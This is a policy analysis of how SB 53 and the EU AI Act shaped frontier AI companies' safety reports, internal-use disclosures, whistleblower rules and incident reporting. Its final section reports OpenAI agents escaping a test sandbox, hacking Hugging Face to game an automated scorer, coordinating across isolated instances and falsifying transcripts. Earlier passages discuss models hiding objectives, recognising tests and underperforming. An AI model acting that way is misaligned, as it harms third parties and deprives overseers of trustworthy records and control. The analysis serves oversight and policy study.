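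| Model | Release | Card | Results on catastrophic risk | Legal or framework reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | None at release; one later | None at release | None at release |
| Grok 4.20 | By 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Biology, chemistry, cyber, manipulation and loss of control | xAI's framework, not SB 53 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | Biology, chemistry and cyber; a few tests of honesty and similar behaviour | Neither in its introduction nor in its cyber and biology chapters |
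| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026; revised 17 August | As for Grok 4.5 | xAI's framework, not SB 53 |

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) never mentions SB 53, but its introduction seems to follow the statute. It has headings for supported languages, supported output modalities, and intended uses and restrictions, which match four consecutive items on California's list. It also has a contact address, another required item. But it doesn't give the model's release date, which SB 53 requires, and it describes the model as already available to the public. xAI may therefore have published the card after the release.

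The timing is clearer for Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated six days after the launch. If Grok 4.5 is a frontier model and xAI had not published the required information elsewhere by 8 July, it missed California's deadline. xAI published the Grok 4.6 card on the day of release but corrected it within five days, including results on hacking, self-harm and honesty. It listed the corrections in a changelog, so readers can at least see that the first figures were wrong.

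xAI's reports became more punctual, but their coverage of loss of control became narrower. For Grok 4.20, xAI ran an automated audit that put the model in scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. The model acted against its user in 14% of the relevant scenarios and against xAI in 4%, both lower than for Grok 4. xAI also tested whether the model could manipulate another model into saying a codeword. Neither the sabotage audit nor the manipulation test appears in the contents of the two later cards, although xAI may have reported such results to the AI Office.

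The later cards read more like product literature. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives its "primary purpose" as detailing the model's capabilities, and most of its 41 pages cover coding, office work, engineering and similar skills. It presents the model's ability to help with AI research as a strength, whereas Anthropic's compliance framework treats automated research as a danger to monitor. The introductions to both later cards lack the list of languages and the contact address that Grok 4.20's card had.

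The Grok 4.6 card does have some improvements. xAI gave outside evaluators a version of the model without restrictions, and reports that they corroborated its internal findings on cyber capabilities. The card also gives more detailed results on how often the model refuses dangerous requests. It reports a dishonesty rate of 1.9%, compared with 27% for Grok 4.20, but the two figures are not comparable because xAI changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying. SB 53 does not require a developer to keep using the same test.

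### Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta

Anthropic's reports were already detailed before the duties began. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, counted more than ten evaluations of biological and chemical risk for Claude Opus 4, with human and AI baselines, in 16 pages of the system card. One was a trial of whether the model helped people acquire bioweapons. The November edition noted that Anthropic had run the final tests on the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released, but had not evaluated chemical risk.

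In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's tests for autonomous research and scheming. It also called the company's transparency "continuous" and industry-leading, which suggests that the law did not sharply change that transparency. Anthropic and OpenAI kept using the system card format. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 card lists 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in its references. OpenAI published its GPT-5.3-Codex card with the model in February.

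Google and Meta have both moved towards publishing separate safety documents. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute rated Google's reporting on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed. For Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, Google published a report under its Frontier Safety Framework as well as a model card. The EU duties had taken effect by then but SB 53 had not, so the timing is consistent with an EU effect, though Google may instead have been acting on its own framework. Meta published a *Safety & Preparedness Report* for its Muse Spark model.

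A separate document does not necessarily give better reasons for releasing a model. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which compares documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, proposes a stricter test of whether an outside reader can follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk.

xAI's report on Grok 4.6 does not pass that test for biological risk. It gives a score of 67.4% on a virology test and states that the model is below the framework's safety thresholds, which it takes to mean that the model offers limited practical help to someone already trained. But the card does not state the thresholds, so a reader cannot tell how close the model came to them. SB 53 requires a summary of the results, and the card has one. It does not clearly require the missing step in the argument.

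### Why overall transparency can fall while safety reporting grows

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third and latest edition, found that companies had become less transparent overall. Researchers at Stanford and other universities scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Thirty-four cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks; and 36 cover its distribution and use. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled the information for the other six.

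The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5 and Amazon by 2.

Changes to the Index may explain part of the fall. The researchers revised the indicators substantially and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. In 2024, every company they scored had submitted a report, and many disclosed new information in theirs. But some companies became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

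The decline is compatible with more safety reporting because only ten of the 100 indicators are in the groups on risks and on safeguards built into the model. Suppose a company satisfies 5 of those ten and 50 of the other 90 in one year. The next year, it publishes a much better safety report but stops disclosing most details of its data and computing:

first year: 5 + 50 = 55

second year: 9 + 31 = 40.

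The company's score falls by 15 points even though its safety reporting has nearly doubled. SB 53 could have this kind of effect, since the transparency report it requires does not cover training data, energy use or the model's effects on the economy. The Index found that companies tended to disclose risk evaluations, but with too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the tests. It also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Such overlap can make a model look more capable than it is.

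The Index is more useful as a baseline than as evidence of the laws' effects. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the Index assessed models including Claude 4, o3, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 and Grok 3, all of which came out before the EU duties began. Signatories of the Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. This difference may reflect which companies chose to sign rather than the effect of signing.

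### Can tests of behaviour support safety claims?

A complete, on-time report may still rest on evidence that cannot support its conclusion. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that governments increasingly want evidence that models have no hidden objectives, will not escape control and cannot cause a catastrophe. Developers mostly provide behavioural evidence, which shows how a model responded to tests. A model that hides an objective during testing can give the same responses as a model without one.

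A numerical example shows why this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. A model without one passes the safety tests 99% of the time, and a model with one passes 80% of the time because it usually recognises a test. If the model passes, the probability that it has a hidden objective is:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 8%.

The developer has learned very little. If the model hides its objective perfectly and passes 99% of the time, the probability stays at 10%. By contrast, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model can troubleshoot a dangerous laboratory protocol. If a capable model would fail the test 5% of the time and an incapable model 99% of the time, a failed test reduces that chance from 10% to about 0.6%.

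The contrast suggests the best reply to the objection, which is that many results in safety reports concern capabilities, and behavioural tests can be quite informative about those. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such tests can show that a capability is present and are often adequate for narrow limits on capability. They also accept that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, is not ready to replace behavioural tests. In addition, SB 53 requires developers to summarise their assessments and the results, not to certify that their models have no hidden objectives, and a summary can be true even if the assessments are inconclusive.

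This reply depends on testers getting the model to do its best. In the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 0% on CyberGym, a test of exploiting known software vulnerabilities, and explained in a footnote that the model had refused the tasks. A month later, SpaceXAI used results without safeguards from other developers' system cards where it could, and listed the same model at 78.1%. The second figure is a much better guide to the model's ability, because the first measured its willingness to do the tasks. A model that deliberately underperformed would create a similar error, but the tester would not see a refusal.

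The reply is also weaker when companies draw broad conclusions about loss of control. In its audit of Grok 4.20, xAI found that the model's output expressed suspicion of a test in 9% of cases. The company acknowledged that the model might have suspected a test in other cases without its output showing it. That caveat makes the report more credible, but the main evidence is still the model's behaviour in tests it may have recognised. Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from the model's internal activity. They cite an experiment in which simple classifiers trained on this activity caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 1%. Outside evaluators usually lack the access that such methods require.

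### More reports from xAI, similar ones from the leaders

xAI now publishes safety reports more regularly and closer to release, which is the clearest change under this duty. SB 53 is a plausible cause, since xAI's framework explicitly refers to the law and the Grok 4.20 card includes the statutory items, but it is probably not the only one. xAI had already published a late card for Grok 4 after public criticism, and Axios reported that Grok 4.5 was its first release since going public, which made the company accountable to public investors. The duty also recurs quickly, since xAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September, less than six weeks after Grok 4.6 (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*).

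There is much less evidence that the duty improved the reports themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have continued to publish the same kind of system card as before, and xAI left sabotage and manipulation tests out of its cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. California seems to have raised the minimum standard for whether and when a company reports, but not for how well it justifies releasing a model. The Code calls for that justification, and the AI Office is the only outside body certain to receive it.

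## Models used inside the company and the staff who can report on them

Developers usually use a new model internally before they sell it, so their most capable model is often unavailable to the public. While some staff test it, others can have it write code, run experiments and produce training data for its successor. Anthropic said that its Mythos Preview model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development" and made the staff who used it about four times as productive on average. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites both statements as examples of what companies already reveal about internal use.

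Internal use has some risks that public release lacks. A company may let its own model access model weights, training systems and safety research that it would never open to customers. According to Charnock and colleagues, a misaligned or compromised model with that access could distort the research, insert vulnerabilities into code or poison the training data of later models. A few insiders could also misuse a powerful model that nobody outside knows about. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models showed that a model can cause harm outside the company before its release.

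### What California requires before release

SB 53 requires no public report on a model that stays inside the company. A developer must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as making it available to a third party. Giving an outside firm access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. A company could therefore use a frontier model internally for a year, and have outsiders test it, without publishing anything about that particular model.

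The law covers internal use in two of the ten framework topics: reviewing safeguards before using a model "extensively" in-house, and managing the risks of internal use. The Carnegie Endowment reads this as requiring the company to explain why it believes its safeguards are adequate, but the statute requires the company only to describe its approach. The statute also doesn't define "extensively", so it is unclear whether a trial by 50 engineers would count.

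The other main duty is to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to Cal OES in writing. The developer writes the summary itself, and the statute sets no format or minimum detail and requires no outside check. The agency's page for the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a confidential portal for these summaries and for incident reports.

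The internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and Cal OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The act keeps them more secret than other reports. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries. From January 2027, the two offices must also publish anonymised annual reports on incidents and whistleblowing, but they need not publish one on internal use. The act requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports but does not expressly require it to review the summaries.

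There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A summary might reveal how a company monitors its models or where its security is weak, and the legislature found that publishing this could threaten public safety. But the secrecy also leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the duty works. Cal OES's page doesn't list the number of filings or the companies that have filed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, argues that the law's purpose is to generate evidence for future policy. So far, only a few officials can see any such evidence about internal use. Cal OES does have some relevant expertise, since Michael Chen, who contributed to the Carnegie report, now works there.

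#### When no assessment means no summary

The word "any" creates an incentive problem, because a developer has to summarise only the assessments it has made. Suppose two companies use equally capable models to write their training code. The first checks whether its model could tamper with the code, finds that it could, and must report the finding in its next summary to Cal OES. The second never checks and truthfully has nothing to send, so Cal OES would learn of a problem only at the more careful company.

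Other parts of SB 53 reduce this problem. The second company must describe in its framework how it assesses the risks of internal use, and it must follow that framework. If it promised to assess every model before extensive internal use, skipping an assessment would be a violation even though it had nothing to summarise. The ban on misleading statements also covers non-public ones, so a company that told Cal OES it had found no danger when it hadn't looked could also be breaking the law. But a company that promises assessments only "where appropriate" has much more freedom. The incentive therefore mostly affects how a company drafts its framework, where precise promises already carry legal risk.

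Charnock and colleagues similarly worry that public disclosure could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely, in case they find something embarrassing. Confidential filing should weaken that motive, since competitors and journalists will not see the result. A simple amendment would help more by requiring every large developer to state each quarter which internal models it had assessed and which it had not, so that a company that avoided looking would have to admit it.

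The schedule also means that Cal OES may not receive a summary of a model's internal use until after the model is released. Suppose a developer starts using a model internally on 5 January, releases it on 10 March and files its summaries at the end of each quarter. The public gets a transparency report three weeks before Cal OES gets the summary that covers the internal use. Quarterly reports are better suited to tracking long-term trends, such as growing reliance on models for research, than to warning officials about a particular model.

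### The gap before a model reaches the EU market

Most of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on a provider placing the model on the EU market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Some duties start earlier, such as the duty to notify the Commission about a model with systemic risk, which may apply while the model is still in training. Signatories to the Code of Practice also agree to run lighter evaluations at set points during development.

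| Stage | California: SB 53 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights | Notice to the Commission; lighter evaluations by signatories |
| Use only inside the company | The framework must cover it; confidential summaries of any assessments | No periodic summary; full duties only if the use counts as placing the model on the market |
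| Release | Public transparency report | Signatories send a Model Report, which also describes earlier and expected uses |

A company's internal use of a model can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others. Lawyers could read "essential" narrowly, to cover only a model that the product needs in order to run, such as an unreleased model that screens customers' requests. They could also read it broadly enough to include a model that wrote much of the product's training code, because the company could not have built the product in the same way without it.

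The narrow reading fits the research exemption better, because under the broad reading almost any model that helps researchers would lose the exemption. But the narrow reading would leave out some of the riskiest internal uses. For example, a company could use a model for eight months to design and train a successor, then retire it and sell only the successor. Under the narrow reading, the first model would never have been on the market, and the AI Office might never receive a report on it.

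The Code does not fully close this gap. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that a Model Report describe how the model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The AI Office could learn a good deal about a model's internal history from this description, but usually only when the model reaches the market. Charnock and colleagues also point out that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies what developers should disclose about internal use.

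### What developers could disclose about internal models

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of disclosures to fill this gap. The list covers internally deployed models, which they define as any models that a company uses for privileged tasks such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same models. This is sensible because a public model with access to the company's training systems poses risks that it does not pose when customers use it.

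The list covers capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. It includes, for example, how long models work without human direction, the share of the company's internal inference (the computing used to run models) that goes to these models, which uses the company prohibits and roughly how many employees have access. The paper selects four items as the most useful for the least burden on companies:

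| Priority disclosure | Closest voluntary example that the paper cites |
|---|---|
| Which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond | OpenAI's description of its monitoring and escalation process |
| How internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones | Anthropic's account of a leap in cyber capabilities in Mythos before its release |
| Which safety measures apply | Anthropic's 24-hour period of alignment tests before wide internal use of Mythos Preview |
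| What share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how | Only general statements about use, such as OpenAI's that its researchers used Codex to debug a training run |

The fourth item would probably give outsiders the most new information. Suppose a company's engineers make 2,000 changes a month to its training code, and experts review 1,800 of them (90%). The company then gives the work to a model that makes 20,000 changes a month. If the same experts still review 1,800, the share falls to 9%, although the company can truthfully say that it has kept all its reviewers. A general statement that "humans oversee our models" could describe either case.

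Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report on their use of internal models every 90 days, or sooner if that use changes significantly. Companies would publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They could base the public summary on the ones they must already send to Cal OES. Charnock and colleagues prefer a regular report to a section in each system card, because a card might leave out internal uses unrelated to the model the company is releasing.

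There are reasonable objections to disclosure. Details of safeguards could help attackers or a misaligned model evade them. News that a competitor had moved much of its computing power to internal research could make other companies speed up. A company might also use a rival's weak practices to excuse its own. Delaying or summarising the most sensitive information would address some of these concerns, but a regulator's findings could still embarrass a company.

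A larger weakness is that outsiders cannot easily check the reports. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because the developers' published frameworks create a record that regulators can use if claims later prove false. That seems optimistic when nobody outside the company can see the model or how staff use it. METR has begun to provide a partial check. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks.

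This access and most of the examples above go beyond what SB 53 requires companies to make public, so they are weak evidence that the law has made companies more open about their internal models. They do show that companies can publish some of this information without revealing their most sensitive secrets.

### Whom the whistleblower rules protect

Employees may be the only people who can tell the state that an internal assessment is missing or misleading. Before SB 53, they had little protection if they reported a danger that broke no law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this in an open letter (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). They also objected to broad confidentiality agreements.

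SB 53's strongest protection is for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such a report. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

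The act also makes retaliation easier to prove. Suppose a covered employee tells the Attorney General in May that the company skipped a promised risk assessment, and the company dismisses the employee in June, citing poor performance. The employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can block retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from speaking up.

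Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

Other employees have weaker rights. They can report legal violations, including violations of SB 53, under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 preserves. An engineer on a product team could therefore report that the company had broken its safety framework. But SB 53 would not protect the engineer for reporting a catastrophic danger that the framework did not address and no law prohibited.

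SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk also limits what covered employees can safely report. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* gives the example of an employee who reports that models can foster emotional attachment and contribute to psychotic episodes. That report would probably not qualify for protection under SB 53, but it would under the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers any substantial and specific danger to public health. Sayidali and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated. SB 53's favourable rules of proof would probably not help her, because her concerns did not involve a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

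#### The late amendments

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection and weakened the safeguards that critics had sought. The clearest loss was protection for contractors, who may do some of the same testing as employees. Before its hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) that the amendments had appeared in print only late the previous week, so some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

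Covered employees have real protection and favourable rules of proof, so "illusion" is too strong a word for their situation. It is fairer for contractors, and for other staff who want to report a danger that is not yet illegal. Staff can use these protections only if they know about them, so SB 53 requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year.

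#### The EU channel and company policies

In November 2025, the AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has also protected people who report such breaches. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, and in some circumstances it protects people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act. It is broader than SB 53 in these respects, but it generally protects only people who report a breach of the law, so someone who reports a dangerous internal use that falls outside the AI Act might not be protected.

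Changes in company policy that the laws caused are harder to find. OpenAI retreated from its lifelong non-disparagement agreements in 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign one at the risk of losing nearly $2 million in vested equity. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for the retreat, which came more than a year before SB 53 became law. OpenAI also publishes a "Raising Concerns Policy" that explains how employees can report problems, but its publication does not show how often staff use it or what happens to them afterwards. The Attorney General's first annual report on whistleblowing may give some indication of how many covered employees have made reports to the state.

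### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

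The researchers dispute this account, and in a joint letter they denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face breach. He was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation and said talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang gave a different explanation, saying she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and had reported it within minutes. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch and colleagues, 2026),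 a commentary by advocates for whistleblowers, sets out her account and Balesni's.

SB 53 probably does not protect the disclosures at issue, although Representative Greg Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers". The researchers may well have been covered employees because they worked on safety, but the act's list of protected recipients does not include METR or other private organisations. Before the researchers gave their accounts, Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research organisation LawAI, said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups. He withheld judgement on whether the dismissals were acceptable. Nolan also concluded that the researchers probably would not qualify as whistleblowers under existing law.

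There is no public evidence that any of these rules played a part in the dismissals. OpenAI cited its own information policies, while the researchers cited their job duties and safety concerns. If one of them had also reported a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 to a manager or the Attorney General, and that report contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to meet the higher standard of proof. Neither side's published account describes such a report.

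The case also shows a problem with relying on outside evaluators, which is that staff who deal with them must decide what to share and have no clear legal protection if their employer later decides they shared too much. Two days before the dismissals, according to Koch and colleagues, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Bullock thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to private safety groups, and a company does need to keep its security details secret. A narrower rule could protect good-faith disclosures to an evaluator the company has engaged, on the subjects it engaged the evaluator to examine. This would protect an employee in the position Korbak describes and still let OpenAI punish leaks to anyone else.

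## Incident reporting and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. The breach was the first public test of SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents. The state agency that receives these reports concluded that OpenAI did not have to file one. The public learned of the breach mainly because the companies involved chose to describe it.

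### What developers must report, and how quickly

SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents, according to the enacted text on AGORA:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
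- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can apply when nobody is injured and the damage is below $1 billion. For example, someone could steal the weights of the world's most capable model without triggering a report, as long as nobody was injured.

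California's law gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES, while New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Under both laws, a developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's law does not require developers to report more kinds of event, because it defines a critical safety incident identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

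The report can be very short. Cal OES's reporting form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a company attacked by a model could file its own report if it knew or suspected that a frontier model was responsible.

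The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents without undue delay is harder to apply to an accident during internal testing, because most of the Act's duties for general-purpose models start only when the provider places a model on the EU market.

#### How California narrowed the definition

California's legislature considered a much broader definition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it in a July 2025 analysis of the bill, two months before Newsom signed the final version.

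| Event | Bill in July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or theft | Always reportable | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
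| Deception of the developer | Outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | The same, and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

By September, the legislature had limited some of the categories to events that result in harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. The catastrophic harm category became slightly broader because its casualty threshold fell, but the other three became narrower. Reports in those three categories are the most likely to warn officials before a disaster.

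### The breach and the disclosures that followed

In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The models were working as agents, which take actions on a computer without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could see their full ability. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and the other was a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

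The agents were trying to do well on the test. OpenAI first said they had gone looking for the answers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records and gave a somewhat different explanation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

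Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. The company had also informed law enforcement. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents might be responsible, told Hugging Face the same day, and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. A week later, OpenAI (2026) reported that the models had also used exposed credentials to access four accounts on four other services during the incident.

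OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July, notified its testing partner and the organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

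Meta followed on 5 August, saying that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing after a mistake by the testing company Irregular gave the model internet access (Reuters, 2026). Irregular was also Anthropic's partner in the tests that led to Anthropic's three incidents. On 7 August, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive with concerns about the company's containment, its monitoring and how it authorised weaker safeguards for tests.

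### Did the breach meet the legal definition?

Shortly after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena checked the breach against SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. They ruled out the three categories that require actual harm, since nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. That left the deception category, which applies only when several conditions are all met. They thought the breach might meet some of them but doubted that it met them all.

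#### Deception of the developer

Under this criterion, a model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. In July, it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide their actions or had used every means they could find to complete the task.

Two reports in August supplied much of the missing evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied clearly expressed interest in tampering with transcripts, the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents falsified some entries, though only on a small scale. OpenAI also found explicit attempts at deception, but said that none of the attempts to manipulate transcripts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately saw.

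Both reports indicate that the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer and made little or no attempt to fool people. OpenAI could therefore argue that the deception and the subversion were separate, because the agents subverted its controls by hacking their way out of the test environment, while the deception concerned only their scores. The opposing argument is that the scorer belongs to OpenAI and that a developer also relies on transcripts to monitor its agents, so falsifying them deceives the developer. The August evidence makes this argument considerably stronger than it was when Arnold and Llerena wrote.

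#### A test designed to elicit the behaviour

The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, noting that OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking within a controlled environment and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

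The narrower reading fits the text better, because the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. For example, if a developer tells a model to hide its actions from a monitor, to see whether the monitor catches it, the test is designed to elicit deception and the developer would have nothing to report. It would be odd to extend the exemption to deception the developer didn't expect during a test of some other ability.

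#### Materially increased catastrophic risk

Arnold and Llerena considered this condition the hardest to satisfy. The agents took some data and credentials from a technology company, which is far less severe than the deaths or billion-dollar damage that count as catastrophic. Nearly every improvement in a model's abilities could increase the risk somewhat, so a very loose reading would make the condition meaningless.

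But the condition depends on what an event shows about future risk, not on how much harm it did. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The breach involved both. OpenAI called it "unprecedented" and said it implied that hacking abilities seen in tests also work on real-world systems. A court could reasonably treat that as evidence of increased risk. The statute gives no test for whether the increase was "material", so that would remain a matter of judgement.

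The breach was arguably reportable, but not clearly so. Anthropic's incidents fit the definition less well. By Anthropic's account, its models mostly believed their targets were simulated and did not deliberately try to escape. One model recognised that its target was real and continued the attack, but that did not deceive its developer. SB 53 therefore almost certainly did not require Anthropic to report these intrusions into three organisations.

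It is also uncertain whether the EU AI Act's incident-reporting duty applied. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, which makes it easier to argue that it did, but OpenAI attributed most of the activity to its internal research model. OpenAI's July statement does not mention a report to the AI Office. The Commission could not impose fines until 2 August, so not filing a report could not have led to an immediate fine.

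### Cal OES's defence of a narrow duty

Two Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, told them that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

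That is a reasonable description of the law. A phishing attack on an AI company's payroll department, for example, reveals nothing about catastrophic risk from its models. But this defence does not settle whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable, because, unusually, the developer's own models carried out that attack. Mission Local's article does not report which condition Cal OES thought was missing.

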